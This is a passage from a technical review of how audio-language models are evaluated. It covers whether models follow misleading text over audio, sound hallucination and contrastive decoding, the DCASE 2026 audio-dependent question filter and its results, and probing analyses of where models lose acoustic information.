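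TDR = T / (T + A),

where *T* is the number of answers that follow the transcript and *A* the number that follow the audio.

A model that didn't hear the word would have only the transcript to rely on. We can estimate how often this happens from the model's accuracy when it is given only the recording. With two options, a model that guesses whenever it hasn't heard the word will guess right half the time, so the share of unheard words is twice its error rate. The last column, which is not from Billa, gives that share.

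| Model | Accuracy, audio alone | TDR | Most that mishearing could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 | 14.6 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 63.2 | 44.2 |

The models differ widely in how often they follow the transcript, but much of the difference could come from how well they recognise the audio. After accounting for this, 9 to 19 points remain for each of the four models. The estimate is rough because some errors come from misinterpreting the question. Qwen2-Audio got only 77.2 per cent right when given a correct transcript and no audio.

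Mishearing can't be the whole explanation. Billa replaced the audio with a transcript made by Whisper, so the models had to choose between two texts, with the same hints about which to trust. Gemini followed the wrong text 1.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 0.9 per cent. Billa had dropped the items on which Whisper got the key word wrong, which somewhat exaggerates the difference from audio, but even after the correction for mishearing, the error rate was several times higher with audio.

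How often the models followed the transcript also differed between languages. Gemini did so on 8.1 per cent of English items and 31.8 per cent of Chinese ones. Its accuracy on Chinese audio alone was 96.2 per cent, so mishearing explains little of the difference. GPT-4o's rate rose from 11.3 per cent in English to 42.8 per cent in Chinese, but it also heard Chinese considerably worse, which could account for about two thirds of the increase. Qwen2-Audio followed the transcript more often in English (69.2 per cent) than in Chinese (56.2 per cent).

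#### Changing the prompt and retraining

Billa then varied the prompt for Gemini, using the English and Japanese items. With the standard warning, TDR was 19.0 per cent. Labelling the transcript "deliberately corrupted" cut it to 3.8 per cent, and telling the model to ignore the transcript completely cut it to 7.9 per cent. Asking the model to write down what it heard before answering raised TDR to 33.0 per cent. Billa takes the increase as a sign that transcription strengthens the model's reliance on text. The model may also have copied the transcript it was given.

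The last experiment retrained Ultravox on conflicting and agreeing items. Training only the adaptor, which connects the audio encoder to the language model, raised TDR from 49.4 to 75.9 per cent. Training the language model instead lowered it to 25.5 per cent. Billa concludes that the bias towards text depends more on how the language model resolves conflicts than on the audio input. However, both versions lost most of their ability to answer from audio alone, scoring 53.8 and 56.3 per cent where chance is 50.

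This makes the second result odd, because the retrained language model followed the audio on about 75 per cent of the conflicting items but got only 56 per cent right when it had no transcript. It may have learned a shortcut. In the published prompts, the warning that the transcript may be wrong appears only on conflicting items. If the training used the same prompts, the model could have learned to choose whichever option the transcript doesn't support whenever the warning appears, without using the audio. Adding the warning to items with a correct transcript would test this.

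The order of the inputs also matters. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt some of Billa's items with synthetic speech. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70 per cent of the time when the text came after the audio, as in Billa's prompts, but only 47 to 50 per cent when it came before. Ultravox leaned towards the text in both orders. So for some models, part of the apparent bias towards text comes from a bias towards the later input.

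### Words inside the recording

Misleading words can also be in the recording itself, as when somebody says "wonderful" in a furious voice. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from one between audio and written text, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 questions about a speaker's emotion. In the neutral condition, actors say things like "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. In the matching condition, words and voice agree. The conflicting condition uses sarcastic lines from television, and the last condition uses only wordless sounds such as laughs, sighs and breathing. The table gives accuracy from the recording alone, in per cent.

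| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Always the most common emotion | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

A program that always gave the most common emotion would beat every model on the conflicting items, and by a wide margin on the wordless ones. The conflicting set also has at most 381 questions, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance. These scores therefore don't show that models do better with conflicting words than with neutral ones.

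Chen, Guo and colleagues provide a better baseline, the accuracy a model would get if it gave each answer as often as before but assigned the answers at random. For Qwen2.5-Omni this is 10.9 per cent with neutral words and 29.5 per cent with conflicting ones. The model therefore gains 23 points from the recording in the first case and 9 in the second. On sarcastic lines, the models mostly chose "ridicule" or "frustration" whatever the emotion was.

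The neutral condition shows that some models do detect emotion in a voice, since the words contain no emotional cues. But this ability is easily disrupted. When Qwen2.5-Omni also received a transcript of the neutral sentence, which added no words, its accuracy fell from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 34.9 to 41.7. In the matching condition, Qwen2.5-Omni did as well from the transcript alone (36.4 per cent) as from the recording (36.6), so the voice apparently added nothing. These results are decent support for the view that models often rely more on the words than on how they are spoken.

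The wordless results are consistent with the high scores on VocalSound. LISTEN tests whether a model can identify the emotion a laugh expresses, and a model may recognise the laugh without identifying whether the person is happy, excited or mocking somebody.

#### Talking about a kitchen in traffic

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this conflict in acoustic scenes by mixing synthetic speech with real background noise, so that a voice might talk about cooking while traffic passes. The models had to describe in their own words what environment the background sounds suggested. When only the spoken words were misleading, the seven models were right 0.7 to 14.3 per cent of the time, with Qwen3-Omni the best. Adding a false written description lowered the range to 0.0 to 7.9 per cent. People got 75.0 per cent right on a sample of 100 clips.

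These scores are very low, but they don't show how much the misleading words lowered them. Qwen3-Omni might also have struggled to name a traffic scene behind neutral speech. The benchmark contains such clips, and accuracy on them would be the natural baseline, but the main results cover only the conditions where the words and the sound conflict and those with false prompts.

### Asking about sounds that are not there

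A question can mislead a model even without a false description. Asking whether there is a cat in the recording, for example, suggests a cat. When a model reports a sound that isn't there, researchers call it object hallucination. SpotSound's queries about absent sounds, discussed under grounding, also test for this.

*Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) credits Kuan, Huang and Lee with identifying object hallucination in audio-language models in 2024. A model might correctly describe a clip of a barking dog, then answer "yes" when asked whether it hears a cat. Kuan and colleagues built a dataset of about 30,000 questions of the form "Is there a sound of [object] in the audio?", half with the answer "yes" and half "no".

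They chose the absent sounds in three ways. Some were drawn at random from the dataset's other labels, and others were the most common labels overall. The hardest, called adversarial, were sounds that often occur with the ones in the clip, so a model relying on general knowledge would predict them. As with SpotSound's queries, some of these "absent" sounds may be in the clip.

Even when instructed to focus on the audio, Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 82.6 per cent of all questions in the set where the absent sounds were chosen at random. Given its accuracy of 59.4 per cent, this implies that it said "yes" to 92 per cent of the sounds that were present and 73 per cent of those that were absent.

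#### Audio-aware decoding

Hsu and colleagues tried to correct this bias without retraining. Their method, audio-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step of its reply, once with the recording and once with a silent track of the same length. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. The method combines the two sets of scores:

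p = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(with audio) − α · logit(with silence)].

If α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. A larger α favours tokens that the recording made more likely. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 0.5 with the recording and by 1.5 with silence. Counting only these two answers, ordinary decoding gives "yes" a probability of 62 per cent. But the recording lowered the lead, which is evidence that the sound is absent. With α = 1, the new lead is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the probability of "yes" falls to 38 per cent and the model answers "no".

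The table shows the effect on Qwen2-Audio when the absent sounds are chosen at random. The middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and overall share of "yes" answers.

| α | "Yes" when present (%) | "Yes" when absent (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 73.2 | 59.4 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 |
| 1.0 | 85.8 | 33.4 | 76.2 |
| 1.5 | 76.1 | 22.7 | 76.7 |
| 2.0 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 73.8 |

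Up to α = 1, this is a real improvement because false reports fall much faster than correct ones. The method also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about everyday sounds from 71.1 to 81.4 per cent. A little under half of that gain came from the instruction to focus on the audio.

On the adversarial questions, Hsu and colleagues mainly report F1 for the answer "no", which rose from 0.247 to 0.435 for Qwen2-Audio with α = 1. But accuracy fell from 48.7 to 46.0 per cent, below chance. These figures imply that the model had been answering "yes" to about four in five questions, whether the sound was there or not, and now did so for about half of them, still without telling the two cases apart. A program that always answered "no" would get an F1 of 0.67. Questions about the most common absent sounds gave a similar result, with accuracy staying at 50 per cent. Subtracting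 the silent run reduces the model's bias towards "yes", but it can't make the model distinguish present sounds from absent ones if it wasn't already doing so.

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion from a larger comparison of such methods. The methods reliably correct false claims that there is no audio and wrong guesses made under uncertainty, but they rarely correct confident errors. Models that seldom make the first two kinds of error gain little, and some get worse.

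### Hearing or trust

Following the text is sometimes reasonable. A nurse who writes that a patient is laughing in a recording was probably in the room, and a sensible listener would take that seriously. If a model gives weight to what the user writes for this reason, a conflict test measures how much it relies on the user's account as well as how well it hears.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose a listener names vocal sounds correctly with probability *a*, and a written description is correct with probability *q*. Assume that all six sounds are equally common and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. If the listener hears a cough and the description reads "laughter", the odds of a cough against a laugh are

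a(1 − q) : q(1 − a).

The cough is more likely only if *a* is greater than *q*. Qwen2-Audio was right 85.4 per cent of the time without a description, so it should defer to any source that it estimates to be right more often than that. A model that did this could recognise sounds quite well, reason perfectly and still score zero on clips with false descriptions.

Billa's prompts show that a model's answers depend partly on how much it trusts the text. When the prompt called the transcript corrupted, Gemini made four fifths fewer errors on the same recordings, so it must have heard most of the words it had previously got wrong. But trust in the text is a weak justification for the models' behaviour in these tests, because Billa's standard prompt told them to answer from what they heard, and Wang, Deng and colleagues warned theirs that the descriptions might be wrong. A listener weighing two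 sources should also be less sure when the sources disagree, but the two models whose confidence Wang, Deng and colleagues measured were about as confident with false descriptions as with true ones.

Telling the model to rely on the sound reduces the problem, but the test then partly measures whether the model follows instructions. Comparing the result with a choice between two texts, as Billa did, helps to separate following the instruction from using the sound. It also helps to test the model on the same sound alone. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Text Following* for five models on 200 VocalSound clips, with these results in per cent.

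| Model | Right, sound alone | Right, false text | Followed false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5 | 11.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 87.5 | 8.0 | 92.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 56.5 | 3.5 | 80.0 |
| Voxtral-Small | 56.0 | 1.5 | 98.5 |

For the three Qwen models, failure to recognise the sounds explains very little of the drop. Qwen3-Omni is also much less affected by conflicting words than its predecessors, which recognise sounds about as well.

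Gao and colleagues summarise their results over four tasks with a different figure. In 64.1 per cent of cases, the model preferred the true answer to the text's answer when it had only the sound, and reversed that preference when the text was added. This figure is less convincing evidence of hearing than the accuracies in the table. A model that heard nothing would prefer the true one of two answers half the time by luck, and if it then always followed the text, it would show a reversal in 50 per cent of cases. For the accuracies, chance is only 16.7 per cent, because there are six labels.

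The "perception-trust gap" that Xiong and colleagues report has a worse version of this problem. Because the verdict on a model's answer usually changes when the sound changes, they argue that models hear the acoustic evidence but don't act on it. But the verdict only records whether the answer was "correct", "followed the text" or "other". If a model ignores the sound and answers "kitchen" from the words alone, the verdict is "correct" over kitchen noise and "followed the text" over traffic. The same answer gets different verdicts, so a model that hears nothing can get a perfect score for sensitivity.

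Experimenters could measure more directly how much a model relies on the written descriptions by varying how often they are right. They could set the accuracy at 20, 50 or 90 per cent, tell the model the figure, and see whether it follows the descriptions more often when they are more accurate. A model that takes accuracy into account would follow the sound at 20 per cent and often defer to the text at 90, while one that copies whatever it reads would follow the text about equally often at every level.

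A model that relies less on the text also loses some of the help that correct text provides, so any remedy involves a trade-off. Gao and colleagues propose running the model with and without the text. If the two answers disagree and the sound-alone answer is confident, their method moves the model's answer part of the way towards the sound-alone one. On vocal sounds with false text, this raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 57.5 points, compared with 28.5 for audio-aware decoding. When the text was true, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 for audio-aware decoding.

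## Removing questions that can be answered from text

Test designers can remove the questions on which the text helps a model, instead of measuring how much it helps. A task in the 2026 DCASE challenge tried to include only audio-dependent questions, which nobody can answer from the text alone.

The previous year's DCASE questions had no such filter. In *Listening or Reading?*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on them, with one encoder for the sound and another for the text, and then varied the weight of each. On questions about context, such as the time of day, the network scored 63.4 per cent from the text alone and 63.5 per cent with the recording added. On questions about acoustic features, it scored 78.3 per cent from the text alone, although the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 questions. On timing questions, it scored 30.8 per cent with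 or without the recording, so it learned little from the text and nothing more from the sound.

### Four checks on one question

*Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, the organisers' report, describes a filter with four checks. Suppose a recording of a woman talking on a bus is paired with the question "Where is the woman who is speaking?" and the options library, restaurant, bus and park.

First, the organisers replace the recording with silence and ask several audio-language models the question. The organisers discard the question if more than one model picks the right option. Suppose three of five models choose the library, one the restaurant and one the bus. If the right answer is the restaurant or the bus, only one model is right, so the question stays.

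The second check looks for weaker preferences, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. If an option has *n* tokens, and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it reads along, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n).

For an option of one token, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the token a probability of 1/4, as it would if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The organisers calculate the perplexity of each option with a silent track, and discard the question if the right option has the lowest perplexity. Here are some invented figures for the bus question.

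| Option | Silent models choosing it | Probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Restaurant | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Bus (correct) | 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Park | 0 | 0.15 | 6.7 |

The library has the lowest perplexity, so the question stays. Third, a text-only language model tries to answer the question from common sense. It wrongly picks the restaurant, where people often talk, so the question stays again. Finally, people listen to the recording in two rounds of review. They hear the engine and the bell for the next stop, confirm that "bus" is right, and check that the other options are plausible but don't fit the sound.

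A small change in wording could have disqualified the question. If it had asked about the woman "who is telling the driver to stop", most of the models given no audio would have picked the bus.

The official DCASE task page, *Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026), lists the common-sense check before the perplexity check. The order doesn't affect which questions are kept, because a question has to pass every check.

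### Fourteen teams and 3,000 hidden questions

The organisers published 1,607 filtered questions for development and kept another 3,000 hidden for the final ranking. A small part came from MMAU, MMAR and MMSU, and people wrote the rest. The questions cover speech, music and other sounds. One example on the task page is about when a baby first stops crying, and answering it requires both grounding and vocal sound recognition. The published results don't separate grounding, scenes and vocal sounds, so they don't show which of the three is hardest.

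Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, all built on open models. The best scored 58.33 per cent on the hidden questions, the worst 31.87, and the median was 50.87. Random guessing scores 25.46 per cent. Corrected for guessing, the best score falls to about 44 per cent.

The organisers suggest that option lengths and weak distractors raise the score for random guessing above 25 per cent, but neither affects a program that picks at random. A few questions may have fewer than four options. If 2 per cent had only two, that would account for the extra half point. The figure could also come from a single random run, in which case chance could easily produce a difference that small.

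The official ranking by DCASE (2026) also lists Qwen3-Omni, which the organisers ran without further training, at 53.17 per cent. Only 16 of the 36 submissions beat this score, and they came from five teams, so most teams did not beat it. According to the summary, however, the baselines were tested only on the development questions, which contradicts the ranking.

Among the 30 submissions with comparable figures, accuracy fell by an average of 11.91 points from the development questions to the hidden ones, which the organisers had deliberately made harder. The Qwen3-Omni baseline, which nobody had trained on the development answers, fell by 9.31 points, so harder questions probably explain most of the average drop. The largest drops, of about 25 points, came from two teams that had used the development set to choose parts of their systems. The organisers attributed those drops to overfitting.

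### The winner's sound taggers

The winning team, from Chung-Ang University in Seoul, built its system on MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking, one of the better models on TAG-Bench. *Audio-Grounded Hard-Example Training with Acoustic Tagging for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the system. The strongest combines four predictions from MOSS-Audio with two from Qwen3-Omni. It averages each model's log probabilities for each of the four options, adds the averages with a weight of 1 for MOSS-Audio and 0.46 for Qwen3-Omni, and picks the option with the highest total.

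All four versions also use other programs, called taggers, to analyse the recording. Simple rules choose a tagger based on keywords in the question and its options. One tagger measures pauses, another finds when each word begins, a third separates the speakers, and a fourth compares two voices. For music and background scenes the tagger is CLAP, which measures how well the recording matches each answer option. The findings are added to the prompt as a few lines of text above the question, with a warning that they may be wrong and an instruction for MOSS-Audio to prefer the audio if the two conflict.

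On the bus question, MOSS-Audio would therefore receive a similarity score for each of the four places. If "bus" had the highest score, the model could answer correctly by reading the scores. The right answer would depend on the recording, as it should, but CLAP rather than MOSS-Audio would have recognized the scene from the sound. The warning in the prompt is little protection, since most of the models in the conflict tests followed written text even when told to rely on the sound.

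The score of 58.33 per cent is therefore for the whole system. The taggers' contribution is unclear because no team member or organiser has published a comparison with the taggers switched off. An entry from a Chinese Academy of Sciences team gives a rough idea of that contribution. The team used MOSS-Audio without further training and took a majority vote over five orders of the answer options.

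| System | Development | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, with taggers | 70.5 | 58.3 |
| Ten MOSS-Audio predictions, with taggers | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| MOSS-Audio with taggers, no further training | 69.6 | 57.3 |
| MOSS-Audio with taggers, after training | 69.7 | 57.1 |
| MOSS-Audio with voting, no taggers or training | 67.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni baseline | 62.5 | 53.2 |

On the hidden questions, the untrained model with taggers beat the one with voting by 0.3 points, or eight questions. Voting probably helps by about a point, which suggests that the taggers do too, so most of the winner's score seems to come from MOSS-Audio itself. The taggers may not have helped with scenes at all, since CLAP barely beat chance on urban scenes in Zhou and Wang's test, though that may have been a different version of CLAP.

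Running MOSS-Audio on the recording and on silence, each with and without the taggers' output, would settle this. Its score on silence with the taggers' output would show how well it can answer from that text alone.

### Clues that a filter misses

A filter can only remove clues that its own models notice. Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, ran Qwen3-Omni on the challenge's questions with and without the recordings. (Nam's was the second-placed entry.)

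| Input | Development questions | Sample of training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right recording | 65.9 | 89.3 |
| No recording | 30.9 | 57.2 |
| Recording from another question | 29.3 | 45.7 |

The filter evidently worked quite well on the development questions. Without the recording, Qwen3-Omni kept about 14 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 45 per cent for the models that Foo and colleagues tested on MMAU. The organisers don't name the models they used in the silent check. If Qwen3-Omni was among them, its low score is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

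Nam also labelled 402 of the 1,607 questions as easy to answer from the text because the model got them right both with and without sound. This overstates the problem. The model got 1,059 questions right with the recording, and guessing without it would get about 265 of those right, so only about 140 of the 402 need a text clue to explain them.

The training questions had been selected earlier, by a simpler method. They came from AudioMCQ, a collection of 571,118 questions. He and colleagues, several of whom organised the challenge, had run their silence test on this collection with Audio Flamingo 2, R1-AQA and Kimi-Audio. They labelled questions that at least two of these models answered correctly "weak audio-contribution", and the rest "strong". The challenge's training questions come from the strong part, so the three models' average accuracy on them in the silence test was at most a third.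 Yet Qwen3-Omni answered 11,441 of 19,480, or 59 per cent, correctly without any sound.

This is good evidence that a selection made with one set of models doesn't hold for another. Qwen3-Omni is newer and larger, and may be better at predicting which sounds go together. It may also have trained on the captions the questions came from and memorized the answers, which would also let it answer without the audio.

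A stricter filter would use a model trained to answer from clues in the text. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier and Yin and colleagues' network both learned their clues from training data. The DCASE filter, as the organisers describe it, uses models without such training. Researchers could train a text-only model on the 1,607 development questions and their answers, then test it on the hidden questions. If it scored well above 25 per cent, the text of the hidden questions would still contain clues to the answers.

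Such a model might even learn from the filter. After the second check, the right option is never the one with the lowest perplexity. Anyone with the model used in that check could rule that option out and guess among the other three, raising the chance level to 33 per cent. The third check removes every question that the text-only model answers correctly, so the option it picks is always wrong too. If the two models pick different options, ruling out both leaves two, and a guess succeeds half the time. The teams didn't know which models the organisers had used, but similar models often pick similar options.

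### Good questions that a filter throws away

Suppose the first check uses three silent models, and the text of a question contains no clue to the answer. At least two of the models will still guess right 16 per cent of the time. The right option will have the lowest perplexity 25 per cent of the time, and the text-only model will guess right equally often. If these chance results are independent, only 47 per cent of good questions survive all three checks. More survive if the models tend to make the same guesses.

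Losing questions by accident wastes effort but doesn't harm the test. Removing them because they are predictable is more serious, since many questions have answers that are both easy to guess and easy to hear. For example, restrooms usually have flushing toilets and kitchens usually have people chopping food. A filter that removes questions with expected answers leaves those with unexpected ones, so a model will score lower on them than on ordinary recordings. A model that hears half the answers and otherwise picks the most likely option scores 72.5 per cent when that option is right 45 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent when it is right 20 per cent of the time, even though it hears equally well in both cases.

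The first two checks also depend on silence, which may suggest a quiet place such as a library. If the woman had been in a library, the models given silence would have been right, and the organisers would have discarded the question even though the answer couldn't be inferred from its text. Such a filter will tend to remove questions whose answer is a quiet place. Repeating the check with unrelated recordings would show which questions it had removed for this reason. The choice of control seems to matter less for average scores, since Nam's figures for no recording and for another recording differ by no more than two points on the development questions.

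The organisers discuss neither of these effects, but they accept that a model can still answer some questions by eliminating distractors. They suggest replacing the options with free-form answers, which would need a judge without access to the audio. They also want a separate set of questions for tuning. This would help show whether systems did better on the development questions because they had been tuned on them, or because some of those questions come from older benchmarks.

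### The 233 questions that every system missed

All 36 systems got the same 233 questions wrong, 7.8 per cent of the total, and the same 110 right. A program that chose a correct answer whenever at least one system gave one would therefore score 92.2 per cent.

The 36 systems use only six base models, and MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking is the main one in 13 of them, so they are not independent attempts. But six unrelated systems, each right half the time, would all miss only about 47 questions by chance. The organisers attribute the 233 to weaknesses shared by the base models, and conclude that the models need better audio encoders and more training on sound.

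That may be true, but some of the questions could have wrong answer keys. Two rounds of review make this less likely but don't rule it out, and the organisers report no score for human listeners. A third possibility follows from the filter, which keeps questions on which the text favours a wrong option. Systems that can't get the answer from the audio and fall back on the text will then all choose that option.

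The systems' answers would help to separate these cases. If the systems chose many different wrong options, the sound was probably too hard for them. If they all chose the same wrong option, the test could be repeated without the recordings. If they still choose it, the text is misleading them, but if they choose it only with the recording, the answer key may be wrong. People would then need to listen to at most 233 recordings, which would take a few hours.

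### Training on questions that need the recording

He and colleagues also wanted to know whether audio-dependent questions are better for training. They define audio contribution as

AC = [right with the recording] − [right with silence],

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. AC is 1 if the model needs the recording, 0 if the recording makes no difference, and −1 if the recording does harm. Their division into weak and strong uses only the second bracket, however. The strong part therefore includes questions that no model can answer even with the recording, and any that have wrong keys.

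The share of strong questions varied a lot between sources. It was 24.5 per cent for questions from CompA-R, a collection about reasoning, and 73.3 per cent for questions about the timing and order of sounds. By the same rule, 46.1 per cent of the questions in MMAU, 67.1 per cent in MMAR and 64.3 per cent in MMSU were strong.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni in two stages. In the first it learned to imitate correct answers, and the second was reinforcement learning.

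| First stage | Second stage | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 71.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| None | All questions | 78.1 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 74.2 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Mixed | Strong | 76.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| Weak | Strong | 78.2 | 65.3 | 69.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows that begin with mixed questions, because they share the same first stage. Using strong questions in the second stage added 2.1 to 2.5 points on each of the three benchmarks, a small but consistent gain. He et al. also found an advantage on the strong questions within each benchmark, which makes it more likely that the model had learned to use the sound.

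Training that started with weak questions gave the best MMAU score. This order suits MMAU, according to He and colleagues, because models can answer about half of its questions without sound. The score is little reason to recommend the order, since practice on questions that can be answered from the text will help on a test with many such questions. Chen and colleagues showed how much a model can improve on MMAU after training with only silence as audio.

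In the challenge, training on filtered questions showed no clear benefit. Nam kept only the 4,738 training questions that Qwen3-Omni got right with the recording and wrong both without it and with a different one, which avoids the weakness in He and colleagues' rule. Nam then added 237 questions with no recording, for which the correct reply was that the question couldn't be answered from the audio. After training, accuracy on the development questions rose from 65.90 to 66.02 per cent, a gain of two questions. It reached 67.27 when a language model matched badly formatted replies to the options, but Nam doesn't give the untrained model's score with the same help. Two repeat runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 64.16 and 65.21, both below the untrained model.

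On the hidden questions, this system scored 55.90 per cent, 2.7 points more than the organisers' baseline. That isn't clear evidence that the training helped either, because Nam's untrained model had beaten the baseline by 3.4 points on the development questions, presumably because its prompt was better. Adding questions that the model got wrong even with the recording lowered development accuracy to about 61 per cent.

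Kim and colleagues used a finer measure. They calculated the right option's lead over its strongest rival, in log probability, once with the recording and once with silence, and compared the two. For example, if MOSS-Audio gives "bus" 60 per cent and its nearest rival 20 per cent with the recording, the lead is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. With the silent figures in the table above, "bus" trails "library" by 0.52, so the recording makes a difference of 1.62. This measure can detect when a recording makes the right answer more likely without changing the model's choice.

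They used the measure to choose 12,800 of 167,541 questions, including both questions on which the recording helped and examples of several kinds of failure, and trained MOSS-Audio on them by reinforcement learning. Compared with the untrained version, the trained version got one more development question right and about seven fewer hidden questions right. The two versions also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but a large benefit would have been visible.

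The official training material may be part of the problem. Its questions come with reasoning written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for smaller models to imitate. According to Tathe (2026), in *DCASE 2026 Audio-Dependent Question Answering Task*, 68.5 per cent of these explanations do not address every answer option, and imitating them teaches models to rely on text, which the challenge was meant to penalise.

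### AVUT and the pictures in a video

With video, a model can also answer without listening by using the images. *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents AVUT, a benchmark of questions about the sound in videos. A filter that permutes the answers removes questions that can be answered from the text alone.

Permuting the answer options reduces the number of good questions removed by accident. In a simple version, a model without the video answers each question four times, with the right option in each position once, and the designers remove the question only if all four answers are right. Independent guesses would all be right one time in 256, compared with one in four for a single attempt. But a model that prefers "restaurant" in every order will still appear to have found a clue whenever "restaurant" is the right answer.

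*ACVUBench* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, shows how often a model can answer questions about sound from the pictures alone. That version has 2,662 short videos, and the figures here are for questions written by people. GPT-4o, given only the pictures, correctly answered 60.4 per cent of the questions about what somebody said, perhaps with the help of subtitles. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the sound as well, correctly answered 90.0 per cent. On questions about when a sound occurs, GPT-4o scored 33.1 per cent, not far above chance, while Gemini scored 83.4 per cent. The timing questions were therefore a much better test of hearing, even though both kinds were about the sound.

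## Whether the fault lies in hearing or in using what was heard

Even when every question depends on the recording, a wrong answer can mean either that the encoder failed to capture the sound or that the model failed to use what the encoder captured. Researchers try to separate these cases by examining the vectors inside the model, changing those vectors, and asking questions that require little besides hearing.

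### Probing one stage at a time

A linear probe takes a vector *v* from inside the model, often an average over the whole clip, and gives each label *k* a score:

s_k = w_k · v + b_k.

The probe then picks the label with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights *w* and *b* to labelled clips, leave the model unchanged, and test the probe on new clips. A probe is too simple to do much analysis itself, so high accuracy on the new clips means that the vectors already separate the labels.

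Suppose a model correctly names which of six vocal sounds is in a clip 50 per cent of the time, and a probe on its encoder's output does so 90 per cent of the time. The probe must then be right on at least four fifths of the clips that the model gets wrong. To find out what happens after the encoder, researchers train more probes on the projector's output and on successive layers of the text backbone. Here are invented results for three models that all answer 50 per cent correctly.

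| Accuracy (per cent) | Answering fails | Backbone loses the sound | Encoder misses the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on encoder output | 90 | 90 | 53 |
| Probe on mapped vectors | 89 | 89 | 52 |
| Probe on middle layer of backbone | 88 | 70 | 52 |
| Probe on last layer of backbone | 88 | 51 | 51 |
| Written answers | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A better encoder would help only the model in the last column.

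Jo and colleagues' small models nearly fit the "answering fails" column. In one experiment on VocalSound, a model using the Whisper-Small encoder answered 54.0 per cent of questions correctly, while a probe on the last layer of its backbone scored 87.7 per cent. They then retrained only the 15,360 output-layer weights that score the six answer letters, in a backbone of four billion, and accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent.

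The retraining is only weak confirmation of the probe result. The model scores each letter by multiplying its final vector by a row of weights, so fitting those rows to labelled clips is almost the same as training a linear probe, and the two results were bound to be close. The model's answers before the retraining are better evidence. Its accuracy fell to 35.0 per cent when Jo and colleagues used different letters for the options, and rose to 64.5 per cent when it could answer with the name of the sound. The recordings were the same each time, so this 30-point range must come from how the model answers.

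The models had also never been trained on this task. Their training did cover emotions, and on one emotion dataset their answers scored 57.9 per cent, much closer to the probe's 64.3 than on vocal sounds. Much of the gap on vocal sounds may therefore come from a lack of training on multiple-choice questions about sounds, and a commercial model has probably had that training.

Changing the encoder did not help. Jo and colleagues tried three encoders designed to reconstruct sound instead of transcribing it. A probe on EnCodec, one of the three, scored 59 per cent on city scenes, the same as with Whisper-Small. The model's answers were again at about chance.

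### Layer by layer in published models

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, which needs no training. This method applies the model's own output layer to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The study tested three models on a speaker's gender, language and emotion, and on which animal made a sound, with 500 recordings for each. Every prompt ended in words such as "The speaker's gender is", so the next word should be the answer.

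For each layer, they measured how often the right label outscored the others. They then calculated a "critical layer" by averaging the layer numbers, weighting each by how far its score exceeded a threshold 20 per cent above chance. The table gives the critical layer, out of 32, followed by the accuracy of the final answer in per cent.

| Property | Labels | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
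| Gender | 2 | 23.9 / 85.0 | 25.6 / 67.5 | 24.4 / 86.2 |
| Language | 8 | 26.2 / 91.5 | 28.0 / 88.7 | 28.6 / 90.5 |
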